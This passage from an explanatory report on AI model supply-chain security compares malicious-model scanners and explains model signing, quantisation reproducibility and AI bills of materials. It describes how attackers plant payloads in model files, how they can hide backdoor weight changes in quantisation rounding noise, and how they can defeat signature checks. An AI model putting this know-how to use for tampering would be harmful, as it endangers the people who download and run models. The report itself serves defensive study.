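Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found them all harmless. Most were fine-tuned YOLO models that used getattr. They also found nothing malicious among the 685 files without a scan result. However, Hugging Face removes malicious models when it learns of them, so a sample of popular models still online would contain few. The result shows that an "unsafe" label on an established model is often a false alarm, but it is weak evidence about newly uploaded files.

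An "unsafe" or "caution" label therefore means that a file imports something that could do harm, and that someone should investigate why. Nearly a third of the files are labelled "caution", so few users are likely to investigate each one. A "safe" label means only that the scanner found nothing on its lists in that file. It does not cover a Python script or chat template elsewhere in the repository.

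Developers may also never see the label, because they can download a model with a line of code without visiting its page. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the common libraries give no warning when a program loads a flagged model.

### How many organisations scan

The most direct figure on scanning comes from HiddenLayer's 2025 survey, in which 49% of respondents said they scan public models before deployment. Since 97% used such models, about half of the users did not scan them.

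Even the 49% may include some very light checks. Pearcy reports from the same survey that only 32% used a technology solution to monitor or defend their AI systems. Scanning a model is hard without software, so some of the 49% may have been thinking of a general antivirus program or Hugging Face's labels. Others may have taken "monitor or defend" to mean protecting a model already in use. HiddenLayer's question also doesn't distinguish companies that scan every model from those that scan only some.

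JFrog found that 40% of respondents in its 2026 survey used malicious-package detection, compared with 41% a year earlier. It fairly describes this as unchanged, since the difference is well within the margin of error. But the question was about types of application security solution, and the option respondents could choose covered packages, so a company that checks its JavaScript packages for malware but never scans a model file could truthfully have chosen it.

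The 40% may also miss some companies that have this protection as part of a larger platform. The share of respondents using seven or more security tools fell from 73% to 35% in a year, and JFrog suggests that some respondents may no longer count functions built into such a platform.

Anaconda's figure of 70% for automated scanning is the easiest to misread, because it covers software packages but comes from a report on the governance of AI models. The question was how teams validate "the Python packages and dependencies used in your AI models". Respondents could choose several answers, and 61% kept an internal registry of approved packages while 57% reviewed code by hand. A package scanner typically compares the names and versions of installed software with a list of known flaws, so it can find an outdated copy of PyTorch without examining the model that PyTorch loads.

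Only HiddenLayer asked about models, so the best available estimate is that about half of companies that depend heavily on AI scan them. The other two figures measure different practices, so the three figures are not a 40% to 70% range of estimates for model scanning.

### Scanners compared with restricted loaders

Kellas and colleagues tested two scanners and PyTorch's restricted loader on the same models as PickleBall. They counted a restricted loader as accepting a harmless model only if the model loaded and worked.

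| Tool | Method | Malicious models stopped or flagged, of 84 | Harmless models accepted, of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 75 | 236 |
| ModelTracer | Records actions during loading | 44 | 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One permitted list | 84 | 157 |
| PickleBall | A permitted list for each library | 84 | 201 |

Both loaders stopped every malicious model but rejected many harmless ones. The scanners accepted more harmless models but missed some malicious ones. ModelTracer was the worst at detecting malicious models because its list of suspicious actions did not cover everything those models did. One passage of the paper says ModelScan raised no false alarms, but the paper's table and another passage give 16, the number used here.

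PyTorch refused all 95 models from four of the 16 libraries in the test (Flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO) and accepted all 157 from the other twelve. Users of those twelve therefore had little need to rely on a scanner to check pickle files, since the standard loader blocked the attacks and still accepted their models. PickleBall helps mainly with the four libraries whose models PyTorch refused. It loaded 17 of 18 Flair models but only 15 of 51 from the newer YOLO library, where it often failed because the models used inconsistent names for the same component.

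The malicious models in this test were probably easier to detect than average. Earlier researchers had used scanners to find 82 of the 84 on Hugging Face, so the set contains few real attacks that scanners miss. Kellas and colleagues built the other two to get past scanners. At least one of the 84 was not malicious, since Qin and colleagues later ran it in isolation and found that it did no harm.

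### The DITTO evaluation

Qin and colleagues combined the corrected PickleBall collection with their own files to get 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. They ran DITTO three times and averaged the results, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. The counts of malicious models in the table were calculated from the published rates.

| Scanner | Models it could scan, of 1,051 | Malicious models flagged | Malicious models missed | Malicious models it could not scan | False-alarm rate | Average time per model |
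|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 76 | 7 | 9 | 4.9% | 0.16 s |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 85 | 0 | 7 | 28.7% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 82 | 1 | 9 | 99.5% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 4.2 s |

The published miss rates leave out files that a scanner could not process. PickleScan's miss rate is 0%, for example, although it failed to scan seven malicious files. If a company treats the absence of a warning as a pass, all seven get through. Blocking every file that fails to scan would stop them, but it would also block some harmless models, since ModelScan failed to process more than 200 of those.

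Fickling flagged almost everything in this test, with a false-alarm rate of 99.5%, so it did little to distinguish safe models from malicious ones. Its default list permits only a few basic Python functions, but most models also need functions from a machine-learning library.

DITTO's low false-alarm rate supports examining how a file uses a function. Across the three runs, it raised 20 false alarms. In seven of them, the language model described the file's behaviour as harmless but still flagged the file. In the other 13, it had too little information for a firm verdict.

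The result depends heavily on the language model, however. When the researchers replaced the standard version's DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4.1-nano, a smaller and older model, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, it made no mistakes. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that, for example, ran a command to print a message. GPT-4.1-nano's verdict was somewhat reasonable because printing a message is harmless, but a file that can run that command could also run a harmful one.

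The developers ran this test themselves, on a collection that included attacks they had devised. Finding all 92 malicious files also doesn't prove that the scanner misses none, since one that misses 3% of such files would still find all 92 about one time in sixteen. DITTO takes about 20 times as long as PickleScan, which is no obstacle for a company checking a few models a day but could be expensive for a hub with millions.

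### Unsafe, suspicious and malicious

Published counts of dangerous models range from a handful to tens of thousands, mainly because they measure different things. "Unsafe" usually means that a file could do harm, for example because it calls a function that can run commands. "Suspicious" means that a scanner found something unexplained. Calling a file "malicious" requires evidence that somebody built it to do harm, such as a command that sends passwords to a stranger.

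| Count | What it covers | Models counted | Models or repositories in the comparison | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, April 2025 | Models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 51,700 | About 1.4 million repositories scanned | About 3,700 |
| JFrog, 2025 | Malicious models | 495 | 1.4 million new Hugging Face packages in 2025 | About 35 |
| malspark, November 2026 | Malicious GGUF models | 5 | 226,310 GGUF repositories | About 2 |

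Protect AI counted 352,000 issues in the 51,700 models it flagged, or about seven per model. Quoting the larger number as a count of dangerous models overstates it sevenfold, and calling all 51,700 malicious would be a more serious mistake. Nguyen and colleagues found only 16,977 models in Protect AI's public database in January 2026. They do not explain the difference, but the database may leave out models that were merely suspicious or since deleted by their owners.

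JFrog says the 495 models it reported carried live payloads, including reverse shells and code that collects passwords. The rate of 35 per 100,000 is approximate because some of the 495 may date from before 2025 and the 1.4 million new packages include datasets. The malspark project searched for malicious GGUF files, which are harder to use in an attack than pickle files, so its lower rate does not contradict JFrog's.

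All these figures are for published models. A user's risk may be higher or lower than the share of malicious models suggests, because some models on a hub are downloaded more than others and attackers use familiar names and faked popularity to attract downloads.

### Why most alerts are false

Because malicious models are so rare, even an accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

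(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of models that are malicious, d is the share of malicious models that the scanner detects, and f is the share of harmless models that it wrongly flags.

Suppose a company scans 100,000 models, of which 35 are malicious, as JFrog's count suggests. The scanner detects 95% of the malicious models, or about 33. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,965, or about 1,000. Of the roughly 1,033 alerts the company gets, about 3% are real.

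A better detection rate would hardly change this. Even if the scanner found all 35 malicious models, still only about 3% of its alerts would be real. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.03%, or about one false alarm per 3,000 harmless models.

Scanning only the files in which attacks are common helps more. According to Kellas and colleagues, almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. Suppose that 9,300 of the 100,000 models are pickle files, in line with Qin and colleagues' 9.3%, and that these include all 35 malicious models.

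| Models scanned | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 95% | 1% | 33 | 1,000 | 3% |
| The 9,300 pickle files | 95% | 1% | 33 | 93 | 26% |
| The 9,300 pickle files, at DITTO's test rates | 100% | 0.7% | 35 | 65 | 35% |
| The 9,300 pickle files, at PickleScan's test rates | 100% | 28.7% | 35 | 2,659 | 1% |

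This calculation is only an illustration, and its assumption about pickle was more reasonable in 2025 than it is now. The malicious models of November 2026 included GGUF files and a repository with only Python code, which a pickle scanner would not have examined. The table also shows that test results can overstate the share of alerts that will be real in use. More than nine in ten of DITTO's alerts were real in its evaluation, where about 9% of the models were malicious, but only about a third would be at the much lower rate assumed here.

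An alert is still useful evidence. In the first case, it raises the chance that a model is malicious from 0.035% to about 3%, while a pass lowers it to about 0.002%. A sensible response to an alert is to hold the model until someone has examined it, or to use a safetensors copy instead. Deleting the model and reporting an attack would usually be wrong.

A company that downloads 200 models a year would expect about two false alarms a year from this scanner. If it chose its models at random, it would download a malicious one about once every 14 years. Staff who have seen only false alarms for years may start to ignore the scanner's warnings.

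### How flagged models spread

Nguyen and colleagues studied where models in Protect AI's database appear after a scanner has flagged them. They counted 21,313 mentions in public code on GitHub and searched software packages, fine-tuned models and applications on Hugging Face.

Flagged models also reach people who never chose them. GitHub repositories that mention these models had produced 185 packages, mostly container images, which bundle an application with everything it needs to run. On Hugging Face, 1,239 applications used at least one flagged model.

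Fine-tuning spread the flagged models less widely. Only 136 of the 16,977 flagged models had a known fine-tuned version, and the 419 such versions had a total of about 23,000 downloads. Of those versions, 43 were also flagged. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, but according to the study, the parent was also flagged in only 57 cases. Most of the flagged content may therefore have entered when someone fine-tuned or saved the new model, although some parents may never have been scanned.

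Some of these flags are probably false alarms. Ultralytics/YOLO11 had the most fine-tuned versions of any flagged model, with 100. Qin and colleagues cite it as an example of a false alarm, because ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling all flagged it for a harmless use of getattr. Almost a quarter of the 419 fine-tuned versions therefore come from a model that is probably safe.

The findings about developers' code are more robust, because they show how people would load a model whether or not it was malicious. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, and looked for recurring patterns. Some developers passed the model's name straight to a loading function. Others stored it in a variable first, passed it through their own function, or loaded the model only under some condition, such as when a certain file was missing. None of the recurring patterns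 included a hash or signature check. The method picks out only the most frequent patterns, so it could have missed a few projects that made these checks.

The researchers also compared how each program loaded a model with why the scanner had flagged that model. They found 553 places where the code appeared to leave the program open to the problem the scanner had reported. Of these, 533 involved formats such as pickle that can run code during loading. In 272 of the 533, the developer had used a loading function that the researchers class as having no safeguard. In the other 261, a safeguard was available but the developer had left it out or switched it off.

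The figure of 261 probably overstates the danger. It includes code that calls PyTorch's loading function without specifying the restricted loader, which newer versions of PyTorch use by default. The researchers read the programs without running them, so they could not tell which version each user had or whether the program ever loaded the model.

Nguyen and colleagues propose warning developers when they download a flagged model. Programs built with Keras, TensorFlow, Diffusers and several other libraries often fetch models through the same Hugging Face function. A warning or confirmation request in that function would reach developers who never open the model's page. But at the false-alarm rates measured for PickleScan, it would also interrupt them over many harmless models.

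## Signing models and verifying the signatures

Scanners look for harmful content in a model's files, whoever published them. Signatures let a user check the files' integrity and authenticity instead.

### Hashes and digital signatures

A file's hash has the same length however large the file is. SHA-256, one of the hash functions that model-signing software uses, produces 64 characters. Its hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop to the sentence changes the hash throughout, so that it begins ef537f25. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical.

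A hash alone gives little protection if an attacker can replace both the model and the hash displayed beside it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of linked keys. The producer keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. As *Sentry* describes, the signing software hashes the content and uses the private key to sign the hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if the content has changed or was signed with a different private key.

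### The OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) is an industry body that develops security standards and tools for open-source software. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) announced the foundation's format for signing models in June 2025. OMS covers a whole model with one signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that signing each file separately would complicate verification and could leave a user with mismatched files, such as the weights from one version and the configuration from another, both validly signed.

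The producer's software does the following:

1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest, in a fixed format.
3. It signs the manifest.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a separate file beside the model.

The user's software then checks the signature on the manifest, recomputes the hash of each downloaded file and compares it with the one in the manifest. The model passes only if the signature is valid and every hash matches.

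OMS stores the signature in its own file, so it works with any model format and leaves the model's files unchanged. CoSAI points out that a user can check only the files they need, such as the safetensors copy in a repository that also contains pickle files.

Suppose a producer signs a model that consists of three files. An attacker later gains access to the hub and changes the chat template. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

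| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 7c1e…a4 | 7c1e…a4 | Match |
| config.json | 03bf…91 | 03bf…91 | Match |
| chat_template.jinja | e85d…2c | 41a9…f7 | No match |

The signature on the manifest is still valid, but the model fails the check because the template's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also puts the new hash in the manifest, all three files match the manifest, but its signature is no longer valid.

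The attacker has better options against a careless user. The attacker can sign the new manifest with a different key. The signature is then valid, so the user will notice only by checking whose key it is. The attacker can also delete the signature file, which works unless the user refuses unsigned models, or add a fourth file, such as a Python script, that the manifest doesn't list. CoSAI suggests that hubs reject models with such additions.

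If the producer had signed only the weights, the changed template would have gone undetected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* reports that open hubs rarely use signatures that cover everything, because people treat templates and configuration files as code they can keep editing.

### Private keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets producers sign in several ways. The simplest is to use a private key alone. The user then needs a reliable copy of the public key, for example from the producer's website. Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything in the producer's name, and users may never learn of the theft.

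A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A company called a certificate authority usually issues it after checking who the applicant is. The user doesn't need every producer's key in advance but has to trust the authority's checks, which can fail. An attack on the Dutch authority DigiNotar in 2011 led to public logs where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A producer can also issue its own certificate, but the user then needs a reliable copy of it, as with a bare key.

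Sigstore, a free service for signing open-source software, spares producers from having to store a key. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* describes the steps:

1. The producer's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The producer logs in to an approved account, for example with Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that proves control of the account.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is typically valid for about ten minutes.
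4. The software signs the model's manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's public log.
5. Rekor returns proof that the log contains the entry. The producer publishes this proof with the signature and no longer needs the private key.

Rekor's proof uses a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single root hash remains. Changing any old entry would change the root. To show that an entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring hashes along the path from the entry to the root, and the user's software recalculates the root from the entry and those hashes. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

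| Method | What the user must know | Whom the user must trust | How an attacker can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key alone | The producer's public key | The producer, to protect the private key | Steal the private key |
| Certificate from an authority | The producer's name and the authority's own certificate | The authority, to identify applicants, and the producer, to protect the key | Steal the key or obtain a certificate in the producer's name |
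| Sigstore | The account that the producer signs with and the company that provides it | The account provider, Sigstore's certificate authority and the operators of its log | Take over the producer's account |

If someone takes over a producer's account and signs a malicious model, the log makes that signature public, so the producer can discover it by checking for entries it did not make. The log does not prevent the signing, and it offers little protection if nobody monitors it.

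### Adoption by publishers

Google's security staff proposed signing models with Sigstore in 2023. ReversingLabs' *AI and transparency* quotes their argument that signatures would discourage hub owners from swapping models and would help if somebody broke into a hub. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025) reports that one participant at an industry meeting in September 2024 still saw verifying that a model came from its claimed publisher as an open problem.

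NVIDIA was the first large publisher to sign its models routinely. According to CoSAI, every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has come with an OMS signature. NVIDIA puts a "Signed Models" badge on these models' pages and provides a command that lists which models have a signed version. CoSAI's claim covers only NVIDIA's own models, not those from other companies in the catalogue.

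OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing library in April 2025, two months before it announced the specification. In July, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described work with Kaggle on signing models automatically at upload, which would not require publishers to change how they work. The hub would confirm the uploader's identity, get a short-lived certificate from Sigstore, sign the model and display the result.

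The case study reports that its partners integrated OMS into Kaggle, but the work it describes is a prototype and an experiment, and it gives no date for a general launch. It is therefore weak evidence that ordinary Kaggle models are signed.

In October 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* still cited NVIDIA's catalogue as its example of signed models. Operators still had to set up verification themselves, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* describes a Kubernetes add-on that checks a model's OMS signature before the server software starts. Red Hat includes this add-on in a commercial product. The add-on acts only on workloads an operator has labelled for checking.

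### Signed commits on Hugging Face

Hugging Face instead lets users sign their commits, the recorded changes to a repository. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) measured how often people did this in 2023. They examined public models with at least five commits and compared them with Java packages, Python packages and Docker images.

| Registry | What publishers sign | Share signed in 2023 | Share of those signatures that were valid |
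|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Image versions | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Only about 1,240 of Hugging Face's 2.02 million commits were signed, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. That is about one validly signed commit in 6,800.

A commit signature covers one change, not the whole model. The GPT-2 repository, for example, has 26 commits, and a signature on the one that corrected a typing error in the model card would not show who uploaded the weights. A producer could also add an OMS signature for the whole model without signing any commits, and this study would not have counted it.

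These figures imply that at most about 1.2% of the roughly 100,000 repositories had a signed commit that year, and at most about 0.3% had one with a valid signature. Both limits assume that every signed commit was in a different repository. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* says fewer than 2% of the hub's models have adopted commit signing, which is consistent with these limits but is not a count of models with fully signed files. There appears to be no published count of OMS signatures on Hugging Face, so the current share of signed models is unknown.

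Commit signatures also give little protection against a breach of the hub. When Schorlemmer and colleagues did their study, Hugging Face displayed whether a signature was valid but did not publish users' public keys, and it declined the researchers' request for access to them. Users therefore had to rely on the hub's own check, and the researchers couldn't find out why three-quarters of the signatures failed.

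### What makes publishers sign

The comparison between registries suggests that rules affect signing more than warnings do. Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, and almost all its packages have them. PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing in March 2018, and the signing rate fell. On Docker Hub, signing increased after the site began showing more information about image versions in 2019. The 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest supply-chain attacks in history, had no discernible effect on signing in any of the registries.

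However, requiring signatures does not guarantee that they are useful. More than a quarter of the signatures on Maven Central failed verification, mainly because the public key had expired, was missing or was faulty. Docker Hub's signing tool checks each signature when it is created, so the researchers found no invalid ones there. Kaggle's prototype uses the same principle, since the hub would do the signing itself.

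Outside Maven Central, Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that if a package already had a signed release, its new releases were about 40 times as likely to be signed as releases in general. They conclude that getting started is the main obstacle. Another explanation is that some maintainers care more about signing, in which case helping others to start might have less effect than one would expect from this difference.

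### The case for signing

CoSAI bases its case on what it calls the claimant model. A producer makes a claim about a model and signs it, and each user decides whose claims to believe. The claim may be that the files have certain hashes, that the producer made the model by a certain process, or that the model has a property such as a particular test score. If a claim turns out to be false, users can tell from the signature who made it and stop trusting that producer.

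The strongest benefit of signing is that users don't have to trust the hub not to alter a model. A valid signature from the expected producer shows that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, whether it came from Hugging Face, a cloud catalogue or a colleague's laptop. CoSAI says this completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but that is true only for users who verify the signature and know which producer to expect.

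Some of CoSAI's other claims are too strong. It says that signing makes producers immune to claims of negligence or liability, but offers no legal argument. A signature could equally be evidence against a producer, since it proves that the producer released a faulty model. CoSAI also says that signing helps to detect unauthorised copies, but the signature is a separate file, so someone who copies a model can leave it out.

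*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* argues for making misuse visible, as public logs do for website certificates. Many attacks depend on deception or stolen passwords, which no technical measure can fully prevent. A log also makes it harder to target one victim with a special version of a model, because everyone can see which version the producer signed.

The paper considers the objection that signing is too expensive. Its researchers measured the cost on a server with 128 virtual processors and 240 GB of memory:

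| Model | Size of all files | Time to hash | Total time to hash and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 GB | 1.05 s | 1.48 s |
| Gemma-7B | 48 GB | 1.73 s | 2.23 s |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 GB | 157 s | 158 s |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 GB | 1,941 s | 1,941 s |

Hashing takes nearly all the time for large models. Checking a signature adds only about six milliseconds, but the user also has to hash the files. The times for the two smaller models are probably optimistic. They imply a speed of nearly 30 GB a second, which suggests the server was reading files already in memory. Llama-3.1-8B would take around 26 seconds at the largest model's speed of about 1.2 GB a second.

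For most models, such a delay is a minor inconvenience. It is more serious for a company that often starts new servers with very large models, especially as CoSAI recommends checking a model after download and again just before loading it. Each check of Llama-3.1-405B would take about half an hour on the researchers' server.

The paper also responds to the objection that machine-learning tools are changing too fast for a standard, arguing that model hubs can introduce signing without waiting for every framework to change. NVIDIA's catalogue supports this argument, but NVIDIA controls both the catalogue and the models it signs. Signing would be harder to introduce on a hub with millions of independent publishers.

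Much of this advocacy comes from a small group of people. Mihai Maruseac of Google co-wrote the 2023 proposal, the position paper and the OMS announcement, and was an editor of CoSAI's paper. The four documents are therefore not independent endorsements, though the shared authorship does not make their arguments wrong.

### Few users verify

As far as is known, none of the surveys discussed so far covered whether organisations verify model signatures. The closest evidence comes from Nguyen and colleagues' study of code that loads flagged models. None of the recurring patterns in that code included a hash or signature check. Most of those models probably had no signature to verify, so the result reflects whether publishers sign their models as well as whether users check them.

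To verify a Sigstore signature, the user also has to know and enter the signer's expected identity and the provider of that identity. A large producer can publish these details on its website, but for the many individuals who fine-tune models, the hub page may be the only source. If the page belongs to an impostor, the user will enter the impostor's details and the check will pass.

A hub can make verification easier by checking signatures itself and displaying a badge, as in Kaggle's prototype. Most users would probably rely on the badge alone. It protects them if someone tampers with a file in the hub's storage, but an intruder who controls the website could display the badge beside any model. CoSAI therefore wants users to verify signatures even when the hub has already done so.

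### Quantised and fine-tuned copies

The producer's signature on a model does not cover quantised copies, which many people run. The person who made a copy can sign it, but that signature shows only who published the copy. A dishonest publisher could add a backdoor during quantisation and then sign the result.

In principle, a user could check the copy by quantising the original again and comparing the two files. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined whether this is possible for the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two had no GGUF weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation reliably, although 148 had source material that the researchers considered recoverable.

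The result of zero is less serious than it sounds, because no GGUF file could meet that part of the test. The format has no field for the computer and software settings used to build the quantisation program. Publishers could have given these settings on the model card, but none did, though nineteen cards named the release of llama.cpp, the software that made the copy.

These settings matter because they can affect how numbers are rounded. Some builds of llama.cpp combine a multiplication and an addition into one step and round once instead of twice. The difference is tiny, but it can change the scale calculated for a block of weights and therefore the stored data. So two honest people can start from the same model and get files with different hashes.

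The researchers tried to recreate eight quantised files from four repositories with unusually good documentation. Using only the model cards, they could not reproduce any of the files in Q4_K_M, a common four-bit format. After they added the rounding setting and, for some models, the exact treatment of each group of weights, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one type of processor and five on another. Files from another repository, made with an older release of llama.cpp, did not match.

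One setting made the results identical on all the tested platforms and worsened perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by only 0.06%. But publishers would have to select it because it is not llama.cpp's default.

Accepting files that are almost identical would be risky. The researchers found that an attacker could hide random changes to up to about 0.2% of the weights among normal rounding differences, and their statistical test did not detect a more targeted change. They recommend that whoever quantises a model sign a statement listing the original weights, the settings and the other inputs, so that others can reproduce the file exactly. The signed statement would not help if the original model were malicious, because an honest copy would reproduce the harmful behaviour.

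Fine-tuning is harder to repeat, since it needs the training data and much more computing power. CoSAI proposes a chain of signatures in which each new producer signs the new model and links it to the model it was built from. If every producer took part, a user could follow the chain back to the original. But one unsigned model breaks the chain, and each link depends on the honesty of whoever signed it.

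Adapters further complicate signing because users can combine them with different base models. Three base models and ten adapters make 30 possible combinations. Thirteen signatures would cover the separate parts, but none would show that anyone had approved a particular combination. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* warns that current approaches to signing by several parties become much more complex as the number of combinations grows.

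### Malicious or compromised signers

Google (2025) says that signing a model during training and verifying it at every later step guarantees that users can trust it, provided that nobody has compromised the training system. But a model can meet that condition and still be unsafe if its training data was poisoned or its producer is dishonest. In an announcement, CoSAI (2025) goes further and claims that automated verification eliminates manual security reviews. Automated verification can replace manual checks of where a file came from, but somebody still has to examine what the model does.

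An honest producer can also sign a malicious model by mistake. If an insider changes the weights after training but before signing, the signature covers the changed version. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and adding another signature at publication, so users can compare the two. Someone who controls the training system could still tamper with the model before either signature exists.

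Stolen credentials are probably the more common danger. *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* cites researchers who found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023, and notes that some accounts can change hundreds of models. If producers sign with a key or account separate from the hub, a thief with only the hub token cannot create a valid signature.

Automatic signing at upload weakens this protection. In Kaggle's prototype, the hub confirms the publisher's identity, so anyone who can upload from a stolen account may also get a valid signature. An intruder who controlled the hub's login system might be able to sign models as any publisher. Sigstore's log would still record each signature, but the publisher would have to notice the false entry and warn users, who might already have run the model.

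Signatures can still help after a harmful model is discovered. Investigators can find other models signed with the same identity, and companies can block them all at once. This works best against producers with a reputation to lose, because an attacker who signs with a free email account can open another one.

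## Recording where a model came from and what it contains

A company needs written records of how a model was made and which of the company's systems now depend on it, because a signature can show who released the model but can't show either of these.

### Four kinds of record

Companies keep several kinds of records about models, and people often confuse one kind with another. The table shows what each might contain for the mail-sorting model described earlier, a fine-tuned version of IBM's Granite.

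| Record | What it covers | Who writes it | Example for the mail-sorting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The models an organisation uses | The organisation | The model's name, the customer-service team that runs it and the date it went into use |
| Model card | What the publisher says about a model | The publisher | Intended use, licence, test scores and base model |
| Provenance record | How someone made the model | The producer, ideally through software that writes it during training | The version of the training code, the settings, and hashes of the parent model and the training files |
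| AI bill of materials (AIBOM) | What an AI system contains | Whoever builds the system | The model, its parent, the datasets and the libraries that load it |

A company can have one of these records without the others, such as an inventory that includes a model whose origin nobody knows. The provenance record is the hardest to replace, because nobody can work out from finished weights exactly which data and settings produced them. An AIBOM draws on the other three records, so it repeats any mistakes in them.

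These distinctions are somewhat less clear in the standards. Ecma International, a standards body, publishes a specification that covers machine-learning bills of materials and includes a standard layout for model cards.

The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of the components in a piece of software. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that every AIBOM should include or accompany a full SBOM, because an AI system is also software. They make this argument in *Driving AI Transparency*, a policy memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

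### An AIBOM for one fine-tuned model

The memo discusses 23 possible fields, ten for each model and 13 for each dataset. Friedman and Leiserson consider 18 practical today and the other five harder to standardise. The next table applies the main fields to the mail-sorting model, assuming the company downloaded it from Hugging Face and has no contact with the person who fine-tuned it.

| Field | Entry | Can the company fill it in? |
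|---|---|---|
| Model name and identifier | The account name and model name on Hugging Face | Yes |
| Model version | The commit hash | Yes |
| Model integrity reference | A hash of the downloaded files | Yes |
| Model supplier | Hugging Face, where the company got the model | Yes |
| Model licence | The licence on the model card | Yes, if the card gives one |
| Model lineage | IBM's Granite 3.1 | Only by repeating the publisher's claim |
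| Dataset name and version | The data used for fine-tuning | Only if the publisher named it |
| Dataset integrity reference | A hash of that data | **No**, unless the exact version is public |
| Data sensitivity | Whether the data includes personal or confidential text | **No**, unless the publisher describes or shares the data |
| Data origin and country | Who wrote the original messages, and where | **No** |
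| Data processing history | How someone cleaned, filtered and labelled the data | **No** |
| Software components | The loading library and everything it depends on | Yes, from an SBOM |

The company can fill in the fields that identify the model, which is enough to check whether it is running a file just reported as malicious. The fields it can't fill in are mostly those that would help it discover that the model was trained on poisoned data.

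Some fields are also ambiguous. The memo defines a model's origin as the organisation that originally created, trained or published it. For the mail-sorting model, one company might enter IBM and another the person who did the fine-tuning, so a search for either name would miss the other company's entry. Datasets are also hard to record, since one that changes every day may have no version number, and a hash of a large shared folder of documents soon goes out of date.

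Even a direct contract with the producer may not fill the gaps. Friedman and Leiserson note that many of the largest commercial producers treat their training data and model lineage as trade secrets, so this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. They recommend recording it as a "known unknown" instead of omitting the field, so that a reader of the AIBOM can tell whether the information was unavailable or was never requested.

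### The formats and what changed in 2024

Software can search an AIBOM only if it is in a standard file format. The two main formats for SBOMs are CycloneDX, from the software-security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. New versions of both came out in April 2024.

Version 1.5 of CycloneDX, released in June 2023 according to the project's version list, could already describe AI models. It had fields for a model's parent, intended use and limitations, and for the hardware and software needed to run it, according to FOSSA's *What's New CycloneDX 1.6*. For AI models, version 1.6 mainly added environmental information, such as energy use and carbon emissions. OWASP's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM* lists these fields beside others for performance trade-offs and fairness assessments. Such fields may interest buyers but do little to protect them from a malicious model.

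Version 1.6 also added support for attestations, according to the CycloneDX release notes. This addition is more general and probably more useful for security. In this format, attestations are machine-readable claims that a product or process meets a certain standard. The CycloneDX announcement presents them as a replacement for evidence in PDFs and spreadsheets. A supplier could use one to state that it had tested a model in a particular way, and link the claim to the test results.

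SPDX 3.0 added separate sets of fields for AI models and for datasets. Friedman and Leiserson report that both formats can now record information about models, datasets, provenance, lineage and licences. They see the remaining problem as a lack of agreement on which fields every supplier should fill in.

### Government proposals

CISA argued in 2023 that software bills of materials (SBOMs) should cover AI models and the data they depend on. In June 2025, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, a group of cyber-security agencies from the G7 countries, set out the general idea in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 12 May 2026, it published a list of "minimum elements" that its experts had worked on from August 2025 to February 2026 (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026).

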